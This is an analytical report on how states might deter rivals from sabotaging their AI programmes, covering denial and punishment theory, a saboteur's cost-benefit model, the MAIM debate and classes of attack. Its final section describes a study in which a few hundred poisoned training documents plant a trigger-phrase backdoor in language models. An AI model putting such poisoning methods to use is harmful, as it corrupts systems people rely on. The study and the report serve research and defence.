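# Deterring State Sabotage of AI Development by Denial and Punishment

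## What does it mean to deter sabotage of an AI programme?

Deterring sabotage of an AI programme means persuading a rival state that trying to damage the programme would not be worth it. Strategists developed most of the theory of deterrence during the Cold War to deal with invasions and nuclear missiles, and later writers have tried to apply it to hacking. The problem arises again with frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, because a state that fears a rival's lead may find it easier to slow the rival down than to catch up. In this report, the builder is the state whose programme may be attacked, together with the companies under its protection, and the saboteur is the rival considering the attack.

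An AI programme consists of people, data, software, chips, data centres and a power supply, and each can be sabotaged in different ways. A rival might recruit, frighten or even kill researchers and engineers. It might corrupt the data from which a model learns, or interfere with the software so that a training run fails or, less visibly, produces a worse model. It could tamper with chips on their way from the factory or damage them once they are in use. The data centres that house the chips, and their power supply, are also exposed to kinetic attack (missiles, drones and explosives). Developers can recover from some of this damage. *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) points out that they track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last sound copy, so they lose progress but not the whole project. Espionage differs from sabotage because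 a spy who copies a model leaves it working, but the two are hard for the victim to tell apart. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019) observes that one state's defensive reconnaissance in a foreign network can look to the other state like preparation for an attack.

### Denial, punishment and defence

The vocabulary comes from Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist. In a passage at the start of *Reimagining Deterrence* (2018), by De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, Snyder describes deterrence as the power to dissuade, in contrast with the power to compel. One party threatens a sanction if the other does something forbidden, or promises a reward if it refrains. Neither has to be military. In Snyder's sense, a builder can deter a rival by threatening to cut off its trade or by offering it a share in the benefits of AI. Many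 later writers use "deterrence" only for threats and choose a broader word for the whole effort. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army by Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, calls that effort dissuasion and treats deterrent threats as one part of it.

Snyder drew the distinction between denial and punishment in a 1959 monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and developed it in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Torsvoll (2017), in a review also titled *Deterrence and Defense*, credits him with noticing it first. Deterrence by denial works by convincing the opponent that it cannot, or probably cannot, reach its goal. Deterrence by punishment works by threatening unacceptable harm in response, whether or not the attack succeeds. Snyder had territory and nuclear weapons in mind. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence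 Strategy during the Cold War*, denial means the capability to stop an enemy from taking land, and punishment means the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Denial works differently for AI programmes than for territory. An invader has to hold the territory it takes, so the defender can keep denying it that territory for as long as the war lasts. A saboteur wants only to cause delay, and once it has done so it has achieved its aim. The nearest equivalent to retaking lost ground is resilience, the ability to resume work quickly. A builder that relies on denial therefore has to convince the saboteur either that the attack will fail or that its effects will end too soon to matter.

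Denial is easily confused with ordinary security because the two look much alike. Snyder's 1961 book set out to join deterrence and defence in one framework, which first required distinguishing them. In the words that Yamashita quotes, deterrence works on the enemy's "intentions", while defence reduces the enemy's "capability" to do damage. Either can exist without the other. Torsvoll gives Snyder's examples: a country may be able to resist an invasion without being able to devastate the invader's homeland, and another may be able to devastate the invader without being able to stop it. Similarly, a small state could run well-protected AI laboratories without being able to retaliate against anyone, and a nuclear power could leave its companies' laboratories unprotected.

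An AI developer that keeps a spare copy of its models and code at a secret site can recover faster from an attack, but the copy deters nobody, because a saboteur that has never heard of it will plan as though it did not exist. This is why *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) requires that the attacker know what the defender can do. Mazarr and colleagues go further, arguing that the value of any deterrent step depends entirely on how the potential aggressor perceives it. It follows that a bluff can deter for a while with no defence behind it.

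To be deterred by denial, a saboteur must not only know about the defences but also expect to fail. *The Cyber Deterrence Problem* (Brantly, 2018) uses France's Maginot Line as its example of failed denial. The fortifications were well known, but they covered only one way into the country. Brantly concludes that a defender has to leave the attacker no reasonable alternative. This is a demanding standard for an AI programme, since a builder that has sealed its networks but not vetted its staff still leaves saboteurs a way in.

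Snyder also had a rule for deciding how much to spend. As Torsvoll explains it, a state should minimise the sum of the expected cost of an attack and the cost of being prepared. The expected cost is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A builder should consider both deterrence and defence, because deterrence lowers the probability and defence lowers the damage. A secret spare copy only lowers the damage. If the builder lets the saboteur learn of it, the copy may also lower the probability, but the saboteur may go looking for it. Brantly gives two contrasting examples of the cost of being prepared. The United States spent billions of dollars on ways to defeat the Russian S-300 anti-aircraft system, which costs about $100 million apiece. Israel fires two $50,000 interceptors at a rocket that costs Hamas $500 to $1,000. Neither ratio carries over to AI programmes,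 but the examples show that defence is not always cheaper than attack or always more expensive.

### Who deters whom

To deter sabotage of an AI programme, in the sense used here, is for the builder to discourage a saboteur from attacking so that it can carry on with its work. Much of the writing on AI and deterrence is about a different threat, which is easy to confuse with this one because both involve the same states and the same acts of sabotage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the saboteur threatens to wreck the builder's project to deter it from racing for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

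The two threats depend on different information. The saboteur's threat can work without attribution (establishing who carried out an attack). A builder that expects some rival to ruin its project if it goes too far has a reason to hold back, even if it will never learn which rival did the damage. MIRI classes this threat as denial as long as the attacks target the dangerous project itself, since the builder gives up because it expects to fail. It becomes punishment when the saboteur threatens to hit other things the builder values.

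The builder's threat of punishment usually needs attribution. Glaser (2011) argues in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security* that a state cannot credibly threaten to respond if it cannot determine who attacked it. There are exceptions, since a salvo of missiles leaves little doubt about its origin, and a builder willing to punish the innocent could in principle threaten every likely suspect at once. For hacking, insider sabotage and tampered parts, the builder otherwise has to identify the culprit first. Deterrence by denial does not need attribution, which Uribe and colleagues count as its advantage, because strong defences and quick recovery discourage an attacker whether or not anyone could identify it.

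The saboteur under MAIM has a different difficulty, knowing when to strike. MIRI's essay sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the red line, the limit that brings a response when crossed. The builder must be unable to do what the deterrer wants to prevent without crossing the line, the deterrer must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it lies. MIRI doubts that a red line around fully automated AI research meets these conditions, since AI capabilities advance in many areas at once, surprise even their developers, and can keep improving after training. The builder's own red line, that rivals must not damage its programme, is much easier to state. Even so, a rival can approach it in small steps, entering a network, staying there, and then causing faults that might be accidents.

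Keeping the two relations apart also prevents a mistake about what counts as success. A builder that hardens its data centres strengthens its own deterrence by denial but weakens its rival's threat to maim. People who think that threat keeps the peace will see the hardening as a problem, while those who fear sabotage more will welcome it.

### The saboteur's calculation

The effect of denial and punishment is easiest to see in a simple model of the saboteur's choice. Sabotage pays when

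**p × G > c + q × r × L**

Here p is the chance that the operation succeeds, G is the value to the saboteur of the delay it would cause, and c is the cost of the operation. The chance that the builder identifies the saboteur is q, the chance that it retaliates if it does is r, and L is the loss that retaliation would inflict. The left side is the saboteur's expected gain. The right side is the cost of the operation, which the saboteur incurs in any case, plus the expected loss from retaliation, which it may suffer even if the operation fails.

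These ingredients are standard. Glaser's four components of deterrence, which Brantly quotes, are the benefit of the action, the probability of achieving it, the costs the defender will impose, and the adversary's estimate of the probability that the defender will impose them. The inequality above splits the last of these into q and r because being unable to trace an attack and not daring to answer it need different remedies. The chance q also has to include the chance of noticing the attack. Uribe and colleagues warn that a victim may not detect a cyber attack for weeks or months, and a model can also train badly for innocent reasons.

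In one older formula, which Yamashita attributes to the American political scientist Alexander George, the aggressor instead enjoys its gain only if the defender does not retaliate. That may suit an invasion, where the response can drive the invader out, but retaliating against a saboteur cannot give the builder its lost months back. The saboteur keeps G even while it suffers L, so the threat of retaliation has to be correspondingly stronger.

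Denial mainly lowers p. Hardening also raises c, because the saboteur needs more time and better people, and resilience lowers G by shortening the delay. Punishment raises L and r, and better attribution raises q. Since q, r and L are multiplied together, the threat of even a severe punishment does not deter a saboteur who is sure of staying anonymous. Some measures contribute to both denial and punishment. Close monitoring of a data centre, for example, makes an intrusion more likely to fail and to leave evidence. Snyder himself, quoted by Yamashita, remarked that no "absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment is possible.

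As an invented example, let G = 100, p = 0.6, c = 5, q = 0.4, r = 0.5 and L = 150. The expected gain is 0.6 × 100 = 60 and the expected cost is 5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 150 = 35, so the saboteur has an expected net gain of 25. The table varies G, p and r and holds c, q and L fixed.

| Case | G | p | r | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
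| Stronger defences | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| More credible retaliation | 100 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| Greater fear of the rival | 400 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 240 | 35 | 205 |
| Greater fear, both measures | 400 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 120 | 62 | 58 |

With G at 100, either halving the saboteur's chance of success or making retaliation nearly certain after identification is enough to deter it. If fear of the rival raises G to 400, the two together no longer suffice. Deterrence would then require pushing p below 0.0875, less than one chance in eleven, by denial alone, or raising L above 1,175, nearly eight times the original figure, by punishment alone. Making the threat more credible would not be enough, because even if identification and retaliation were both certain, an L of 150 would leave the saboteur 85 ahead. The measures still help each other, since with r at 0.95 the defences need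 only bring p below 0.155 instead of 0.0875.

The figure of 1,175 is optimistic because it assumes that L can grow without lowering r. Yamashita, drawing on Snyder's 1959 monograph, describes the probability of retaliation as generally low for punishment and high for denial, because a defender hesitates to carry out a hugely destructive threat, especially against an opponent that can reply in kind. If the larger threat halved r to 0.25, L would have to exceed 2,350.

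Spending more on denial does not necessarily lower p proportionally, either. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, uses a similar inequality for war, in which denial lowers the aggressor's chance of winning and punishment raises its costs. Each unit of punishment adds a fixed amount to those costs, but the first units of denial have almost no effect on the chance of winning, the next have a large effect, and the last have a small one. This result depends on his assumption that battle favours the stronger side out of proportion to its strength, which has no obvious counterpart in hacking. But Brantly's point about the Maginot Line gives a separate reason to expect the first units of denial to have little effect for AI programmes too, because closing one route barely lowers p while others remain open.

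Nakao's inequality also includes the aggressor's payoff from leaving things as they are, which is only implicit in the inequality above. The saboteur's calculation sets that payoff at zero. A state that expects to fall steadily behind would set it lower, and the difference should be counted in G. Mazarr and colleagues give the example of Soviet leaders considering an invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, who were so worried about losing a client state that they played down the risks of invading.

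Every term is the saboteur's own estimate. If it believes that p is 0.6, it will act on 0.6, even if the builder's engineers could show that the true figure is 0.1. Its leaders may also be risk-averse enough to decline a gamble with a positive expected value, or desperate enough to take one with a negative expected value. They may not make the calculation at any single meeting. In the wars that Mazarr and colleagues reviewed, the conviction that force was necessary usually formed over months or years, and participants later had trouble saying when they had decided. A builder facing covert sabotage is unlikely to know when its rival has begun to seriously consider an attack, so its defences and threats have to be in place, and believed, all the time.

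The jump from 100 to 400 in the example is invented, but there is evidence that G matters. Mazarr and colleagues examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, and studied four episodes in depth. They concluded that the aggressor's motivation comes first and sometimes decides the outcome, since weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter and intensely motivated ones can be impossible to deter. Their cases concern invasions, and nobody has a comparable set for AI, but the same arithmetic applies. Besides using denial and punishment, the builder can therefore try to lower G by giving the rival less reason to fear the programme. Mazarr and colleagues recommend this kind of reassurance alongside threats.

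## Why would a state sabotage a rival's AI programme?

A state has a reason to sabotage a rival's AI programme if it expects to be much worse off once the programme succeeds. This expectation determines G, the value of the delay in the saboteur's calculation. A government that only wants its own companies to sell more AI services would gain a little from delaying a competitor, but hardly enough to justify attacking a nuclear-armed state. A government that expects to lose its independence might accept almost any risk. The arguments about AI sabotage mostly concern this fear, and they come partly from an older theory of why states start wars to stop others from rising.

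### Why promises do not reassure a declining state

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would do better to agree on the outcome beforehand and avoid destroying things they both want. One of his answers is that some agreements will not last. A rising state can offer its declining neighbour generous terms today, but once it is stronger it has no reason to honour them, and no court can make it do so. On Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

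In an invented example, two states are dividing 100 units of wealth and influence, 10 this year and 90 in later years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything for good, and each loses 15 units in the war. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 to either state, so both would prefer a lasting split of 60 to 40 in the rising state's favour. But next year the rising state's chance of winning will be 90 per cent. Fighting over the remaining 90 would then be worth 0.9 × 90 − 15 = 66 to it, so it would concede at most 24. Even if the rising state also gives up all of this year's 10, the declining state gets at most 34 by waiting, less than the 35 it can expect from attacking now.

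Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), generalised the point, arguing that large, rapid shifts in power make war hard to avoid. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls only from 50 to 45 per cent. The worst bargain it might have to accept next year is then worth 0.45 × 90 − 15 = 25.5, and with this year's 10 it would have 35.5, slightly more than it gets from war. When power shifts slowly, states can keep adjusting the terms. Much of the dispute over AI sabotage is therefore about how quickly AI will shift power. A state that expects AI to change the balance of power as gradually as railways did has little reason to attack a rival's data centres.

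*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS, considers one way a state building advanced AI could bind itself. The United States could write into the specifications of its AI models that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block any attempt to build a model without this rule. Delaney suspects that the US government would not want to constrain itself so much. A rival would also need some way to check that the rule was in the models and not only in the specifications.

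He also suggests a source of reassurance that does not rely on promises: a state might be strong enough to defeat any rival but still expect to lose more than it gained by doing so. If the United States reached that position, a confrontation with China could divert resources from its rapid growth, deprive it of the gains from trade, and put American cities at risk from any Chinese warheads that survived. China might find this more reassuring than a pledge, because restraint would be in America's own interest. But if American power grew further, a confrontation could do the United States little harm, and China would lose that reassurance.

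A state loses much less by sabotaging a rival than by fighting the war in Fearon's argument, so a smaller shift in power is enough to make sabotage attractive. But the benefit is also smaller, because sabotage only delays the rival. The saboteur has to use that time to catch up, negotiate or prepare another attack.

Fearon's example also assumes that everyone can see the shift coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped that assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They observe that most sudden shifts in power result from a decision to invest in weapons. If a rival could see the investment as soon as it began, the threat of a preventive attack would deter the investment, and peace would hold. But if a state can hide the investment, it may hope to finish the weapons before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on ambiguous evidence. Their example is the American invasion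 of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more often they will hit states that were not arming. If the same holds for AI, easy and reliable sabotage would lead to more mistaken sabotage. An AI developer with no plans for superintelligence could lose a data centre because its rival could not rule them out.

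### The MAIM argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) applied similar reasoning to AI and proposed MAIM. Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and answered its critics.

The first reason Hendrycks and Khoja give is fear of domination. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them. They mention missile defences, drones and destructive cyberweapons, but think the lasting advantage in research matters more than any single weapon. Such a state might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its good intentions, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for instance, that American assurances would reassure Russia. This is Fearon's commitment problem with an unusually large shift in power.

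AI development could speed up sharply through what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They distinguish this from present practice, in which AI assists people. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that nobody can close. Rivals would also have reason to fear the process itself, because humans would oversee very little of it and might lose control of the result. Loss of control would endanger the builder's allies too, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the allies would be right to fear it.

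These two fears would lead to different behaviour. A state that fears domination could relieve that fear by stealing the model instead of sabotaging the programme. But stealing a dangerous model would not protect a state that fears loss of control, which would also have to restrain its own programme to be consistent. The builder would also have to offer different reassurances for each fear. An American pledge not to attack China would not reassure Chinese officials who worry that the Americans will be unable to control what they build.

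The argument also holds that rival states have the opportunity for sabotage. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax and the supply chains for the best chips as fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that the builder would rather spend on staying ahead. They conclude that capable states, having both motive and opportunity, will threaten to sabotage any project that seems to endanger their survival.

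MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage, which does no damage but lets a state learn what its rival is doing and what it could attack. The next steps are covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, open cyberattacks, and kinetic attacks on data centres. The last is broader hostilities that extend beyond AI. Delaney's own list of steps includes the assassination of researchers and, at the far end, nuclear detonations. He expects each step to be much less likely than the one before.

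Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM is already the default situation between AI powers. Delaney points out that this is both a prediction that rivals will restrain each other this way and a recommendation that policymakers make the arrangement more stable. The prediction has less support than the recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja give reasons why states would want to sabotage AI projects and would be able to, but they cite no case in which a state has done it. They compare MAIM instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, which would be odd if fear of sabotage were already holding builders back. It fits better with a situation in which the motive is growing but nobody has yet made the threat.

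### One estimate of the odds

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with China as the possible saboteur and the United States as the builder, and estimates the probability of each claim, assuming any earlier claims are true.

Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment, meaning the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power, if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The best reason to believe this is that automated AI research could turn a small American lead into unrivalled military dominance. China's nuclear arsenal is a reason for doubt. China can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and even a clever attempt to disable its missiles would probably leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. He also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American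 counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

Given that expectation, he puts the chance that Chinese attacks set American AI development back by at least six months at about 60 per cent. Governments will take large risks to preserve their sovereignty, and China would have no way to hold the United States to its word afterwards. But Chinese leaders would also fear escalation, particularly if Washington had publicly committed to retaliate. Sabotage would also be unnecessary if China could prevent a decisive American lead by following closely behind, perhaps by stealing American models.

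Delaney also gives about 60 per cent to the last claim, that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care little about strategic dominance and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. But the attacks might not stop the work if the United States could continue it in hardened underground sites or spread training across many locations. Washington might also dismiss Chinese threats as bluffs, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

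Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25. The estimates are one author's judgements, not based on a set of past cases, and small changes in them affect the product considerably. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 per cent.

For a builder estimating the risk of an attack, the relevant figure is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6) rather than Delaney's 25 per cent, which also requires the United States to give in after the attack. Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months, but his definition of an effective attack already includes a delay of that length. On his figures, serious sabotage is considerably more likely than a settlement in which the builder holds back.

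He notes that the claims affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response, so a builder that makes its resolve believable lowers both the 60 per cent chance of an attack and the 60 per cent chance that it will retreat. He also thinks Russia may have a stronger motive than China, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

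### Would the rival notice in time?

All of this assumes that a rival will recognise the danger while it can still act. Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in an earlier critique of MAIM, doubted that governments have the foresight. So did David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay with the seven conditions for successful deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They add that many American security analysts already know these arguments, and that Chinese analysts are presumably just as alert.

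Agencies may well gain access to a rival's networks without anyone at the top having thought about superintelligence. But political leaders decide whether to use that access for an attack that could start a war, and they have to believe in the danger. The evidence that China's leaders do is mixed. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. He also finds that AGI does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

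Wildeford and Delaney also questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could widen a gap of months very quickly. That speed would also make sabotage harder to time. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that if those are wrong, states could agree on an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety. Both sides are relying on forecasts. Delaney observes that the motive for sabotage is strongest at intermediate speeds, because a rival would not see a very fast advance coming and would have no lead to fear from a very slow one.

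Several critics share MIRI's doubts that MAIM has a usable red line for when a state would attack. A builder could add computing power and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that its rival never has an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation on its own, but their more important answer is that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO airspace. No one has specified what a jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO never responded.

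The examples show that a vague threat can restrain people. They are less helpful on how a state would recognise that a rival had crossed a line. When there is a blackout or a jet flies over Estonia, everyone can see that something has happened, even if they disagree about how serious it is. Nothing so visible happens when AI systems in a laboratory do somewhat more of the research than they did last month. There might also be other reasons why no cyberattack has taken down the American grid, including that nobody has had enough motive to attempt one.

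Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail, early, mild sabotage would itself show the builder that it has crossed a line. Delaney agrees, and expects China to start with mild sabotage and leave room for negotiation. A general fear that someone will ruin the project can deter the builder without attribution, but sabotage works as a warning only if the builder can tell who did it. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software fault, they will fix the fault and carry on, and the rival will conclude that the builder has ignored its warning.

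Poor visibility can also lead a state to attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals cannot observe each other's progress well and that sudden jumps in capability may surprise them. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warn of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but say that they come with any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would reduce the dangers through talks, data centre inspections and ways of verifying where chips are.

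Debs and Monteiro's work suggests that both sides are partly right. States that cannot see what their rivals are doing will be tempted to strike whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM. But MAIM relies on sabotage remaining effective, and more effective attacks lead to more mistaken attacks unless states can also see more of what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe transparency as a way to make MAIM more stable, but it therefore looks closer to a necessity. Stokes acknowledges the same difficulty when he says that AGI may emerge gradually and out of view.

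### When giving in costs as much as an attack

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that even a credible threat might fail to deter a state building AI, because its losses would be "essentially the same" whether it halted development or suffered the attack. Either way it would lose the programme, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis similarly argues that an attack would not be damaging enough to deter a dedicated rival.

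Suppose, using invented figures, that success is worth 100 to the builder, that the rival's sabotage would work 80 per cent of the time, and that halting leaves the builder with nothing. Continuing has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the builder continues despite the poor odds. The threat of sabotage would deter it only if a successful attack did more than 25 in harm beyond the loss of the programme, since 0.8 × 25 = 20.

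Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a builder that refuses to stop. Rivals would signal their alarm through increasingly serious interventions, and the builder would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it kept hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate, everyone would know what it intended and could justify stronger measures. They do not believe a state under this pressure would keep racing no matter what.

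The strongest point in the reply is that the threat can be narrow. If rivals threaten to sabotage only recursive self-improvement, a builder that gives in loses that but keeps the rest of its programme, so halting is better for it than being attacked. Delaney adds that China might agree to restrain its own development in return, in which case the United States would give up a lead without falling behind. Both arguments require the rival to tell permitted research from forbidden research, so the problem of observation remains. The rest of the reply describes what a rival could do after its threat has failed, which offers the builder little reassurance. If threats of sabotage do not stop builders, rivals that are frightened enough will have to carry them out.

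The two sides disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's programme "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. A state that believes it is defending its existence through sabotage will not think it deserves punishment, and may treat its rival's retaliation as a new attack.

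### Sabotage in the policy debate

By August 2026, Washington think tanks were discussing the reverse case. In the CNAS report, Stokes considers what the United States should do if China were about to develop AGI first. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and works out the consequences for the two countries, without predicting that China will develop it first.

The executive summary is restrained about intervention. It recommends a scenario exercise to test "when and how" the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. Leaders who accepted this would see less value in delaying a rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The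 AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

Press coverage of Stokes's report concentrated on its stronger passages. According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling kinetic attacks the final and most dangerous option. The coverage also made the report seem more aggressive than it is. TechRadar has Stokes saying that the United States "should" attempt sabotage, whereas Wilkins has him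 saying only that the laggard "could". Both articles say that he treats AGI as inevitable, although he expressly declines to judge whether it will emerge.

At an online event a week later, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify a military strike on Chinese data centres, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 that draws on the *South China Morning Post*. He also conceded that for decades the American government has not been organised to obtain technical secrets by espionage. This matters because a state that cannot see how close its rival is to AGI cannot know whether it is acting too early. The commentary also quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over uses that may or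 may not come about.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed how close CNAS is to the US government. It described the proposal as a "preemptive strike", but an attack before China has AGI would be preventive, because it would respond to a future danger rather than an imminent one, which makes it harder to justify as self-defence. The editorial shows how a rival can take a proposal to prepare for sabotage as evidence that sabotage is coming, though it does not establish what the Chinese government would do.

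Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf earlier in 2026 show that states will attack such buildings. Iran was already at war, however, and was targeting what it said the centres were doing at the time, not a future superintelligence. Iranian state television said the aim was to highlight the centres' role in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities" (The Intercept, 2026). It was unclear whether the centres had any military use, or whether the strikes hindered anyone's forces. The strikes do weaken one of Delaney's reasons for doubting that China would attack, namely that kinetic strikes on civilian AI facilities lie far outside accepted practice. He had allowed that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

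## How much could sabotage delay an AI programme?

Covert sabotage would probably delay an AI programme by weeks or months, while a large campaign of missile and drone strikes might delay it by one to five years. Nobody has measured either effect on a frontier programme. These estimates come from experiments with small models, interviews with security specialists, wartime attacks on ordinary data centres, and a simulation. The length of the delay largely determines G, the saboteur's gain from a successful attack.

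Sabotage often delays the whole programme by much less time than the damaged site needs to recover. A company with ten data centres might lose one for a year and finish its next model only slightly late. A company that trains its best models at a single site might lose the full year.

### Four classes of attack

A developer that keeps good copies of its trained models, code and data elsewhere can restore them fairly quickly. Copies can't replace chips, transformers or buildings, or recover the time engineers spend finding out what went wrong. The four classes of attack differ mainly in which of these losses they cause.

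Covert degradation of training or data causes more delay the longer it goes unnoticed. As MIRI's essay pointed out, developers can return to the last sound copy of a model, so the delay depends on how old that copy is. Suppose a saboteur corrupts a training run on day 20 and the engineers notice on day 80. If they need ten days to find the cause and then resume from the copy made on day 20, they have lost 70 days. If they notice on day 22 and again need ten days, they lose 12. Returning to an earlier copy also helps less if the fault is in the training data or the code, because the engineers will reproduce it when they run the training again.

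Engineers notice an overt cyberattack on computing, power or cooling at once, so they lose less time before responding than they would with a covert one. If the attackers only erase or lock software, the builder can reinstall it. But if they use the power or cooling controls to damage equipment, as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, the builder has to replace it. Cyberattacks are also hard to repeat, because a victim that finds the flaw the attackers used will fix it.

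Supply-chain tampering leaves the builder with parts that fail or that it no longer trusts. One confirmed case could force it to inspect every similar part, and a large site has many. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports estimates by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory that the Indiana site Amazon runs for Anthropic has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. The inspection might take longer than replacing the parts the saboteur altered.

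A kinetic attack destroys the things that take longest to replace, and it may kill staff. It can shut down a site without hitting the processors by destroying the power or cooling equipment. The Indiana site draws an estimated 751 megawatts, and the densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling.

| Class of attack | What the builder loses | What it can restore from copies | What it must replace or redo |
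|---|---|---|---|
| Covert degradation | Training time since the fault began | Earlier versions of the model, clean data and code | The spoiled part of the run |
| Overt cyberattack | Use of the site during the outage | Software, models and data | Any equipment the attack damaged |
| Supply-chain tampering | Parts, and confidence in similar parts | Almost nothing | Suspect parts, perhaps suppliers |
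| Kinetic attack | Equipment, buildings, possibly people | Models and data held elsewhere | Chips, power, cooling and buildings |

### What the poisoning experiments found

One way to degrade a model covertly is data poisoning, which means planting harmful documents in its training data. Developers take much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption poisoning them would require more documents, and eventually an impractical number.

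Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, but also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it met a particular trigger phrase. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in all.

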